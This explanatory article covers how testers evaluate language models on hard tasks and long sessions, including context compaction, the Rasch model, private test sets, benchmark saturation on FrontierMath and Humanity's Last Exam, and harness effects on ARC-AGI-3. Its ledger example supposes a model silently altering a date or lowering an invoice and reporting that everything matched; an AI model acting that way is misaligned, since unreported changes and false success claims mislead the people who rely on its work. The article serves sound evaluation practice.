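# Testing language models with hard tasks and finding their failures in long sessions

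## What a session contains and what a test result can show

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Companies offer these models as chat assistants and as agents, which can open files, run commands and carry a job through to the end. People test them mainly to find out what a model can do at all and whether its work deserves trust. Easy tasks are poor evidence of ability because every good model passes them. Many faults appear only after a model has been working for a while, so a short session is also poor evidence that its work can be trusted. Interpreting either kind of test requires knowing what the model receives during a session and how much a single success or failure can establish.

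### What the model receives

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context is the tokens it reads to produce one reply, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) counts only the input against this limit, while *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer about the company's coding agent, counts input and output together. Counting both is safer when planning a test, because a long reply also takes up room in the window. Anthropic's recent Claude models have windows of a million tokens, and its older ones have 200,000.

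The harness is the software between the user and the model. It assembles the model's input for every reply, runs the model's tools and determines when the model stops. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts towards the context limit: the system prompt (a fixed block of instructions from the developer), tool definitions, every earlier message, documents and images, the results of tool calls, and the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. Codex also adds a few items that the user didn't type in that session, including a description of which folders the model may write to and the user's saved preferences.

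The model keeps nothing of the session between replies. When the user sends a second message, Codex resends the first one and everything that followed it, and the new input begins with an exact copy of the old input. The model has no other memory of the session unless the harness supplies one, such as a file of notes that it later loads back into the context.

A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. (Bolin uses the word for the whole exchange, from the user's message to the final reply.) During a model's turn, the model can request a tool, and the harness runs it and appends the result to the input. This cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how full the context window is.

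The chat on the user's screen also does not show what the model receives. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature on the company's servers that removes material from the input just before it reaches the model, while the user's own program keeps the complete history. By default, Anthropic's service passes earlier reasoning back to its newer models but removes it for many older ones. With an older model, a conclusion that appears only in the reasoning at turn 6 may therefore be absent from the input at turn 8.

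When the history nears the limit, the harness has to shorten it. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a session with a shorter version, usually a summary. Typically, once the input passes a set number of tokens, the software has the model summarize the conversation and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also passes along the five most recently opened files, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish summaries from selection, where the software keeps some items word for word and deletes others, such as the oldest messages. Unlike selection, a summary can keep an item in a changed form, which is harder to notice than a deletion.

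The full history normally survives in storage, but going back to condense it again for every question is impractical. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 would cost $8 for the reading and $5 for the writing, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore carry the compacted version forward, and each later compaction works on the output of the previous one.

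The summary is written before later questions come up, so whatever writes it has to guess which details will matter. No summarizing prompt can fully remove this problem. The model can recover an omitted detail if it is in a file by opening the file again, but if the detail was only ever in a chat message, nothing in the new context leads back to it.

### One ledger, thirty turns

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model to reconcile a company's March ledger with its bank statement, which means matching 400 ledger entries to lines of the statement and explaining whatever does not match. The session has thirty turns, made up of fifteen messages and fifteen replies. In the first message, the bookkeeper writes, "Change no amount until I confirm." This is a standing instruction, a rule that stays in force for the rest of the session. In turn 5, the bookkeeper mentions that invoice 2214 was for £2,340.00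 but the customer's bank deducted a £12.60 charge, so only £2,327.40 arrived.

This job is small, but it can fill a context window. If each of the ledger's 400 rows takes 30 tokens, reading the file once adds 12,000 tokens and reading it ten times adds 120,000, not counting the statement or the replies.

In turn 30 the model reports an unexplained difference of £12.60 on invoice 2214. At least four different histories could lead to that sentence.

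In one case, the model never had the explanation. Perhaps the bookkeeper gave it in yesterday's session and misremembers giving it in this one. Or it may have been in a note at the end of the ledger file, and the harness's reading tool returned only the first 200 rows. The user sees the attached file and assumes the model received all of it.

A reply at turn 30 can also fail to take account of a message from turn 5 that is still in the context, complete and correct. Anthropic says that recall from the context becomes less accurate as the context grows.

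Compaction produces a third history. At turn 18, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary which records that 260 entries match and that the bookkeeper wants a list of exceptions. The summary omits the bank charge, which seemed settled at the time, although the bookkeeper can still scroll up and read turn 5.

Finally, the model may have overwritten the detail with its own mistake. In turn 12 it drew up a list of adjustments and put the £12.60 against invoice 2241. That list is now part of every later input, next to the correct message, and the model goes by the list. If a compaction then copies the list into the summary and omits the message, only the wrong version remains. (Invoice 2241 now has a spurious adjustment too, which is a useful clue.)

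The final reply is the same in all four cases. What separates them is the record of the inputs:

| What the inputs contain | What happened | Where to look for the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The charge is in none of them | It never reached the model | The user's messages, or the way the harness reads files |
| The charge is in every input from turn 5 to turn 30 | It was present, but the reply did not use it | The model, and the amount of text around the detail |
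| The charge is there until turn 18 and then absent | Compaction removed it | The summary, and the instructions for writing it |
| The input at turn 30 has the charge against invoice 2241 | An earlier error displaced it | The reply at turn 12 |

A tester needs a log of what the harness sent for each reply, and a copy of the chat is not enough. If the provider edits the context on its own servers, the log will contain the unedited version, so the tester has to turn that feature off or record what it removed.

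### Four kinds of failure

The histories above are causes. It helps to have separate names for what is wrong with the resulting work.

A *dropped detail* is a fact or requirement that the model received but that its otherwise sound output doesn't reflect. The £12.60 is an example, except in the history where it never reached the model. In that case, the user or the harness is at fault.

*Lost context* is broader. The model keeps working without the goal, a decision or a standing instruction from earlier in the session, and its later work no longer fits what came before. In the ledger session, the model might start correcting amounts at turn 22 without asking, or reopen entries that the bookkeeper settled at turn 9. Tirmazi and colleagues give an example from programming in which an agent patches a bug and runs the tests, and the long test output triggers a compaction. If the summary keeps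 the patch but not the test output, the agent may no longer have the details of what failed. With only the output, it may have no trace of the fix it had already chosen.

A *silent alteration* is a change that the model makes to existing material without being asked and without reporting it. For example, the bookkeeper asks for a new column that marks the matched entries, and the model, while writing out the whole file again, changes the date in row 217 without mentioning it.

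An *invented fact*, commonly called a hallucination, is a claim that has no support in the cited source, the supplied material or any other evidence. For example, the model might say the £12.60 is a standard fee from the bank's price list, when the session contains no price list and the bank publishes no such fee.

One cause can produce several of these failures. If compaction removes the bank charge, the model drops a detail, and if it then fills the gap with a plausible explanation, it also invents a fact.

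Any of the four can also be a silent failure, an error that the model does not report and the output does not make obvious. The reply at turn 30 is fairly harmless in this respect because the model states the difference and the bookkeeper can respond. It would be worse if the model lowered the invoice to £2,327.40 and said that everything matched, because someone would then have to compare the ledger file with the original to find the error. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a test's transcript, the record of everything said and done in it, from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

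### Capability, observed performance and reliability

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions. We infer it from what the model does in tests. Observed performance is the result of one test, with its own prompt, harness and budget. Reliability is how consistently a model succeeds when it does the same or similar work again.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. "Trying" means only that doing the task is the best explanation of the output, and doesn't imply an inner will.

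When testers ask whether a model can do a task under any conditions, a success carries much more weight than a failure. A tester can support the claim that it can by finding one set of conditions under which the model succeeds, but refuting the claim would require ruling out every other prompt, tool and budget, and nobody can try them all. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools, budget and training that draw out a model's best performance.

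Not everyone defines the term this way. *The Master Key Hypothesis*, as a formal definition of capability, would have a model's score averaged over prompts as well as over questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\, m(\mathcal{M}; q, p)\, \right] \geq \tau$$

Here $m$ is the score of model $\mathcal{M}$ on question $q$ with prompt $p$, and $\tau$ is a baseline. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires the result to hold under small changes of wording. A model that reconciles ledgers only with one carefully built prompt has the capability according to Harding and Sharadin, but may well lack it under this definition, which would at most call the capability latent, meaning that it is present but needs to be drawn out. The existence reading seems better for someone asking what a model could do in skilled hands, while the average over ordinary prompts is closer to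 what matters to someone about to give the model to a whole office.

A single success shows that the result is possible under those conditions, but it may not show the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. They propose checking that the answer changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. In the ledger example, a tester could raise the bank charge to £13.10 and see whether the explained difference changes to match, then reword the message and see whether the difference stays the same. They concede that the check is coarse. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any edit to the input matters, and behaviour alone never fully settles which explanation is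 best.

A single failure shows less. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer could each have caused it. There are four explanations to rule out before blaming the model:

- The task may be faulty. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without naming a location for it, while the automatic check looks in one particular place. It adds that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, a broken task is the likeliest reason. That rule is less safe for tasks that someone has chosen for their difficulty, where constant failure may be genuine; a worked solution that passes the check is better evidence that the task is sound.
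- The harness may be at fault, as with the tool that returned half of the ledger. A test of an agent is always a test of model and harness together.
- The budget may have run out. A model's reasoning uses the same window as its answer, and can fill it before the answer is complete.
- It may be chance. The same model with the same input can produce different output on each run.

Chance also means that a model can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. If a model completes the ledger job correctly in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 98% of the time, but all three will succeed only about 42% of the time. The 98% figure is relevant to a bookkeeper who can recognize a correct reconciliation and discard the others, and the 42% figure to one who plans to use the model every month without checking.

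In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and limited harm from failures. They hold that all four are independent of capability. Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate $p$ is $(2p-1)^2$. It equals 0 when $p$ is one half and 1 when $p$ is either 1 or 0, so a model that fails the ledger job every time counts as perfectly consistent. That is reasonable for someone who needs to know in advance what will happen, but a consistency score needs a success rate beside it. A weaker model can still be more reliable within its range, for example if it matches only identical amounts and hands everything else back to the bookkeeper.

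### Why hard tasks and long sessions belong together

A task's difficulty is separate from its length, since a very hard mathematical problem can have a one-line answer and the ledger job is long but has no hard steps. But many tasks at the limit of current ability, such as moving a large body of code to a new system or carrying out a research project, take hours of continuous work and produce more tokens than the context window holds. (The usual measure of how long a task a model can handle is its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.) On such a task, a model may be able to do every step and still fail because step 40 depends on a figure from step 3 that is no longer in the context. The resulting score can be mistaken for a limit on the model's ability to do the steps, when the failure came from not carrying earlier work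 forward, and a better harness might raise the score without any change to the model.

A failure late in a long session also can't be attributed to length until the tester knows that the model can do the same step in a short one. In the ledger example, the tester can check this easily by opening a fresh session, supplying the two amounts and the note about the bank charge, asking for an explanation of the difference, and repeating the whole test several times. If the model gets it right every time, something about the long session is the likely cause of the error at turn 30, and the record of inputs can narrow it down. If the model often fails in the fresh sessions too, a better summary at turn 18 would probably not have been enough to prevent the error.

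## Choosing tasks near the limit of a model's ability

A test can't rank good models if they all pass it or all fail it, so a tester needs tasks that these models solve only some of the time.

### Why half-solved tasks are the most informative

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that grew up around school and university exams. It places each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability $p$ that a model with ability $\theta$ solves a task with difficulty $b$:

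$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, $p$ is one half. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e$, about 2.7. Because $p$ depends only on the gap between $\theta$ and $b$, a tester can set one model to $\theta = 0$ and measure all other abilities and difficulties relative to it.

Take two models, one at $\theta = 0$ and the other at $\theta = 1$:

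| Task difficulty $b$ | Success at $\theta = 0$ | Success at $\theta = 1$ | Difference (points) | Tasks needed for equal certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | about 1,200 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 | about 1,200 |

Fifty tasks at $b = 0.5$ separate the two models by about 2.5 standard errors, which is usually enough to rule out luck. At $b = 5$, reaching the same certainty takes about 24 times as many tasks, because the weaker model would succeed about once in a hundred attempts and the stronger one about twice.

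The general measure is Fisher information, which compares how steeply the chance of success rises with ability to how noisy a single result is. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, write it as

$$I(\theta) = \frac{(p'(\theta))^2}{p(\theta)\,(1-p(\theta))}$$

In the Rasch model the slope $p'$ is $p(1-p)$, so the information reduces to $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A task that the model solves 30% or 70% of the time still gives 0.21, so $p$ doesn't need to be exactly one half. Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred tasks at 50% therefore estimate $\theta$ with a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred at 99% give a standard error of about 1.0, as large as the gap between the two models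 above.

The total information from a set of tasks depends on the model's success rate on each task, not on its average score. If half of a hundred tasks are trivial for the model ($\theta - b = 4.5$) and half are nearly impossible ($\theta - b = -4.5$), the average score is 50%, but the total information is 1.1. It would be 25 if the model had a 50% chance of success on every task.

Multiple-choice questions need an adjustment, because a model can pick the right option by luck. Li and colleagues use a fuller formula:

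$$p_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the lowest probability of a correct answer to question $i$, set by lucky guesses, and $a_i$, the discrimination, is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. Setting $a_i = 1$ and $c_i = 0$ gives the Rasch model. With $a_i = 1$, four options and a floor of 25%, the most informative question is one that the model gets right about 68% of the time, but its information is only 0.155. A short-answer question at its best provides about 1.6 times as much information.

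### Building a private test set

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) describes an early personal test set of nearly 100 tests, which Carlini, a computer scientist, took from his own chats with language models. He mostly asks models to start a programming project, change existing code, or find something hard to put into a search engine. For most tests, his software runs the model's code and checks the output. In one, it runs a program that should draw the American flag, shows the picture to a model that can read images, and looks for "United States" or "USA" in the description. He used no special prompting because he wanted to know what he would get by just typing his question.

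Some of these tests were near the limit of models' ability in February 2024. Very few models could explain the C expression `-~++*x--`, none could identify a file in uuencode (an obsolete way of writing data as text), and models rarely managed to write code in an assembly language that Carlini had just invented.

Carlini calls the result a benchmark for himself, and doesn't mind whether a model reasoned out an answer or remembered it. That seems fair for questions he will ask again in much the same form. But he published the tests, so later models may have trained on them, and if they did, a pass is weak evidence that they can answer new questions.

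An accounting firm that wanted its own set could proceed like this:

1. *Collect real tasks.* Draw some jobs at random from last year's records, and add the ones that staff found hardest. Record which are which, because only the random ones represent ordinary work.
2. *Grade them by difficulty before any model sees them*, for example by how long a competent bookkeeper needs. This ordering doesn't depend on the models, so it can later reveal a model that does the hard jobs and fails the easy ones.
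3. *Write a check for each answer.* For a reconciliation, the final file should agree with a correct one to the penny. Someone who hasn't seen the answer should also do the job and reach the same result.
4. *Pilot.* Run every task several times on two or three models. Five runs are fairly few, since a model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five about a third of the time.
5. *Drop what every model always solves or never solves.* Li and colleagues discard questions that more than 95% of models get right, and also those where success has almost no correlation with a model's total score.
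6. *Keep the set unpublished.* The answers should also stay out of any folder that the model can open during the test.
7. *Add harder tasks as models improve.*

Some of the dropped tasks are still useful. A few that every model solves can show whether a new version has become worse at something basic. Tasks that no model solves can be saved for later models, provided that someone has independently confirmed the answer. A task that no model solved in the pilot may be solvable with other tools. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an agent with web search, run 16 times, solved 14 mathematics problems that no other model in the comparison had solved.

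The pilot also gives rough estimates of difficulty. If the firm sets its reference model to $\theta = 0$, then $b = \ln((1-p)/p)$, so a task that this model solves in 20% of runs has a difficulty of about 1.4. When new tasks come in, the firm should run the old reference model on them as well, or the old and new difficulties will be on different scales. The final score should come from fresh runs, not the runs used to choose the tasks. A model that failed a task twice in the pilot may just have been unlucky, and counting those failures would bias its score.

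It is hard to verify that a test has stayed secret. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* points out that a model whose training data included a test's questions and answers has an advantage over one that never saw them. One precaution is to keep some questions private. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, published 2,500 expert-written questions and held others back, so that a much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would be a sign that a model had trained on the public ones. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. A firm can take both precautions with its own tasks.

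### Adaptive selection

A test doesn't have to give every model the same tasks. In adaptive testing, each result determines which task comes next, so that the model spends most of the test near its own limit. The system that Li and colleagues built, ATLAS, works as follows:

- It assumes an ability of 0 and begins with the question whose difficulty is closest to 0.
- After each answer it re-estimates the ability from all the answers so far.
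- It calculates the Fisher information of every unused question at the new estimate, and picks at random from the best five. The random choice keeps it from relying on one type of question.
- It stops when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.

If a tester using the Rasch model starts from a standard normal distribution of ability, one correct answer at difficulty 0 raises the ability estimate to about 0.4. The next question will then have a difficulty near 0.4, and a wrong answer will lower the estimate.

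On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark (a fixed, usually public set of test tasks) with 5,600 questions, ATLAS needed 41 questions on average. Its ability estimates differed from the full-test estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. On WinoGrande, another common-sense benchmark, ATLAS used 70 questions and its average error was 0.155, only slightly lower than the 0.167 for 100 random questions. When Li and colleagues converted the estimates back into percentages of correct answers, ATLAS was about as accurate as the random sample. Its main benefit is therefore that it needs fewer questions, which matters much more when each question takes an hour of agent work than when it takes a one-line answer.

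The saving also depends on knowing each task's difficulty beforehand. Li and colleagues had full results from more than 3,000 models, far more data than a firm with sixty tasks and three models has. Difficulty estimates also become less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated one science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. A small team can get part of the benefit manually by sorting tasks into difficulty bands, starting in the middle and moving up or down according to the results.

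Newer work relaxes the requirement that every answer be scored as right or wrong. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores, which suit long tasks that a model can partly complete. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right-or-wrong results with the probabilities that models assign to answers.

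### How quickly hard tests stop being hard

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 non-public problems (13%) in 2025, a record at the time. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which is rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

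Few people expected this. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year, and thought a score of 60–70% was most likely.

The last score, however, comes from a different set of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% is 40 of the 41 private ones. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch had repaired 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If correct solutions to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the old set. That is the worst case, but it suggests that the 38% was closer to the old test's real maximum than it looked. The correction can't explain the whole rise, because to score 97.6% a model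 also had to solve almost all of the problems that Epoch didn't change.

The scores also don't suggest a leak. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old set, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant.

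The two GPT-5 Pro runs show how chance affects results near the limit of a model's ability. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same, so together they solved eight. A tester who had piloted with only one run would have misclassified four problems.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. Phan and colleagues reported 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and, on the questions without images, 13.4% for o3-mini. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam* had Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Test conditions may differ between the leaderboard and the 2025 paper, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

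A score of 55% is close to ideal for comparing models if each question is one they might get right or wrong. If the leading models instead reliably answer half of the questions and reliably miss the rest, much of the exam is already useless for comparing them. Some of the remaining points may also be unreachable, since Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. On Tier 4, nearly all the room for improvement has clearly gone. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra has resolved 3% of the 68 unsolved problems in Epoch's harder successor.

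### The bias from keeping only questions that models fail

Phan and colleagues did nearly the reverse of dropping never-solved tasks when they built Humanity's Last Exam. Before contributors could submit a question, software tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered it correctly. More than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review, and the public set now contains 2,500.

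Keeping only the questions that current models fail guarantees a low score at the start, but it also favours two kinds of unwanted question. The first kind exposes a weakness specific to those models. Suppose models A and B are equally good and each solves half of a large pool, but whether A solves a question is unrelated to whether B does. If the tester keeps only the questions that A reliably fails, A will score 0% on the resulting test and B will score 50%. A later model that doesn't share A's weaknesses will seem much better than A, though it may be no better overall.

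The published scores partly fit this. The top scorer in the 2025 paper, o3-mini, wasn't one of the models used to filter the questions. But Grok 2 wasn't either, and it scored only 3.0%, so either the models of the time shared many weaknesses or many of the questions were hard. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small gains near zero, since a model that failed a question during filtering may get it right on another run.

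The other kind of question that passes the filter is a faulty one. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Stronger filter models increase the share of faulty questions because they remove more of the sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 sound questions remain along with practically all 50 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, it rises to 51%.

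Human reviewers have to remove these, which is hard to do well. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The organizers later added audits and a programme for reporting errors, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) still found a wrong or unphysical official answer in 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined closely. The peer-reviewed version of the exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

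Item response theory can help to separate hard questions from faulty ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions and added an upper limit $d_i$ to the formula, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the official answer:

$$p_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{d_i - c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

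They fitted each question twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$. On a hard but sound question, stronger models agree with the official answer more often than weaker ones do, and the first fit is better. If stronger models agree less often, the second fit is better and the official answer is probably wrong. Of the 200 questions that this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to labels that came mostly from another language model.

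The method works only if some models succeed and others fail. Land and Bikel had to set aside the questions that all models answered the same way, and they treat failure by every model as a warning sign in itself. So if a filter keeps only questions that every model fails, the models' answers can't at first be used to tell hard questions from faulty ones.

For a private set, choosing tasks by their success rates across several models is safer than choosing tasks that one model failed. If the tester filters for failed tasks, the models used in the filter shouldn't be ranked with the others. Testing on an unfiltered sample from the same pool will show how much the filter changed the scores.

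### Hard tasks or representative ones

A tester may not need to know a model's limit. A bookkeeper who hands over the monthly reconciliation, for example, needs to know how often the model will get an ordinary month right. *How Do You Measure AI?* argues that broad benchmarks give some idea of a model's general level but don't show whether it is the best choice for a particular job. In that article, Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives the example of a model that can write a convincing cold email, when what matters is whether anyone replies.

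The two kinds of test would agree if the same tasks were easy or hard for every model, as the Rasch model assumes. Li and colleagues describe two language models that don't fit this assumption. Both got 83.3% of the WinoGrande questions right, but model A did better on the harder ones and model B on the easier ones. Their method rates A at 1.2 and B at 0.6, because it has extra parameters that give more weight to questions that separate models sharply. The plain Rasch model would rate them equally, because it counts only the number of correct answers when both models face the same questions. A is more interesting to someone exploring what models can do, but B may well be the better choice for an office whose work is mostly easy, despite its lower ability estimate.

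A high score on one hard test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that in OpenAI's tables, the model that scores 97.6% on Tier 4 comes last on Humanity's Last Exam. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar gap between those two skills.

A model sometimes fails a hard task because of an easy part of it. In one experiment in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, further training cut a model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks to 25. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing, because a fault in the training had kept it from learning when to stop. With the fault fixed, it scored 66. The paper also recommends grouping test items by the information the model gets, the type of task, the operations needed and the form of the answer. In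 the ledger example, this grouping could show that a model matches split payments well and fails only when it has to return a date in the firm's format.

Defenders of hard tests can rightly reply that representative tests stop being informative once models become good at ordinary work, and that a model's limit matters for judging what it might do when used by a skilled person. These are reasons to use both kinds of test rather than replace one with the other. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would not, on its own, show that a model can do research independently.

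Suppose model A gets 95% of the firm's routine jobs right and 60% of its hard ones, while B gets 99% and 30%. If one job in ten is hard, B is slightly ahead overall, with 92.1% against 91.5%. Once hard jobs make up more than about 12% of the work, A is ahead. A combined score would hide this, so the firm should report the two sets separately and weight them by its own mix of work. The routine set also has to be larger, because 50 hard jobs will normally reveal a gap of 30 points, but it takes around 200 routine jobs to detect a gap of 4 points with reasonable confidence.

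## Giving the model a fair chance to succeed

The accounting firm has its tasks, but a model's scores on them still depend on how the firm runs the test. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the score it could get under the best possible conditions. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, but a tester can see how much the score changes when the conditions improve.

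### Settings that change the score

| Setting | What it costs | How to vary it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task specification | The tester's time | Add one missing requirement and leave the other wording as it was |
| Worked examples | Tokens in every input, and tasks that can no longer serve as tests | Use the same prompt with no example, one and five |
| Tools | Setup, security work, and a less direct comparison with people who lack them | Switch off one tool |
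| Harness | Engineering time and a full set of new runs | Keep the model, tasks, effort and token limit |
| Reasoning effort | Usually more tokens and more waiting | Try every level in the same harness |
| Token and time budget | Money, most of it spent on runs that fail | Run once with a high limit and read off the score at lower ones |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Training data, access to the weights or a training service, and a changed model | Test before and after, on tasks absent from the training data |

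The easiest improvement is usually to state everything the task requires. For the ledger job, that includes where to save the file, how to write dates, and whether anyone will answer questions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that GPT-5 often ended an unattended run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist.

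Models may also leave out things they can easily produce. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) examined 300 stories and pieces of advice from three models and found none in which a miracle or unexplained coincidence solved the problem. Direct requests for such solutions produced them in 75 of 90 cases. The study is weak because one person labelled everything and the ordinary prompts never asked for them, but it illustrates why a tester should directly ask a model to show the ability being tested.

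Worked examples and fine-tuning can teach a model an ability as well as draw out one it already has. If a model's score on reconciling ledgers jumps after twenty training examples fix its date format, it could probably already do the task. If the improvement takes ten thousand example reconciliations, the test shows what the model can learn rather than what it could already do, which is still important if a user could do the same training.

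More elaborate harnesses don't reliably help. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with two general harnesses of its own, one of which was ReAct, a simple loop of taking an action, reading the result and repeating. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's other harness in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that most score differences between coding harnesses were too small to distinguish from chance. It did find that each harness had its own typical failures, such as idling until time ran out, and that these recurred with both models tested.

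A harness can also contain the solution. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one puzzle game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Testers should therefore develop prompts and harnesses on some tasks and measure the final score on others.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

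The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the context features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve its private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. In the official harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action. It could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the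 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result and reported the two changes only in combination, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But ARC Prize's own later runs of Astra show the same pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Difference (points) | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
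| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

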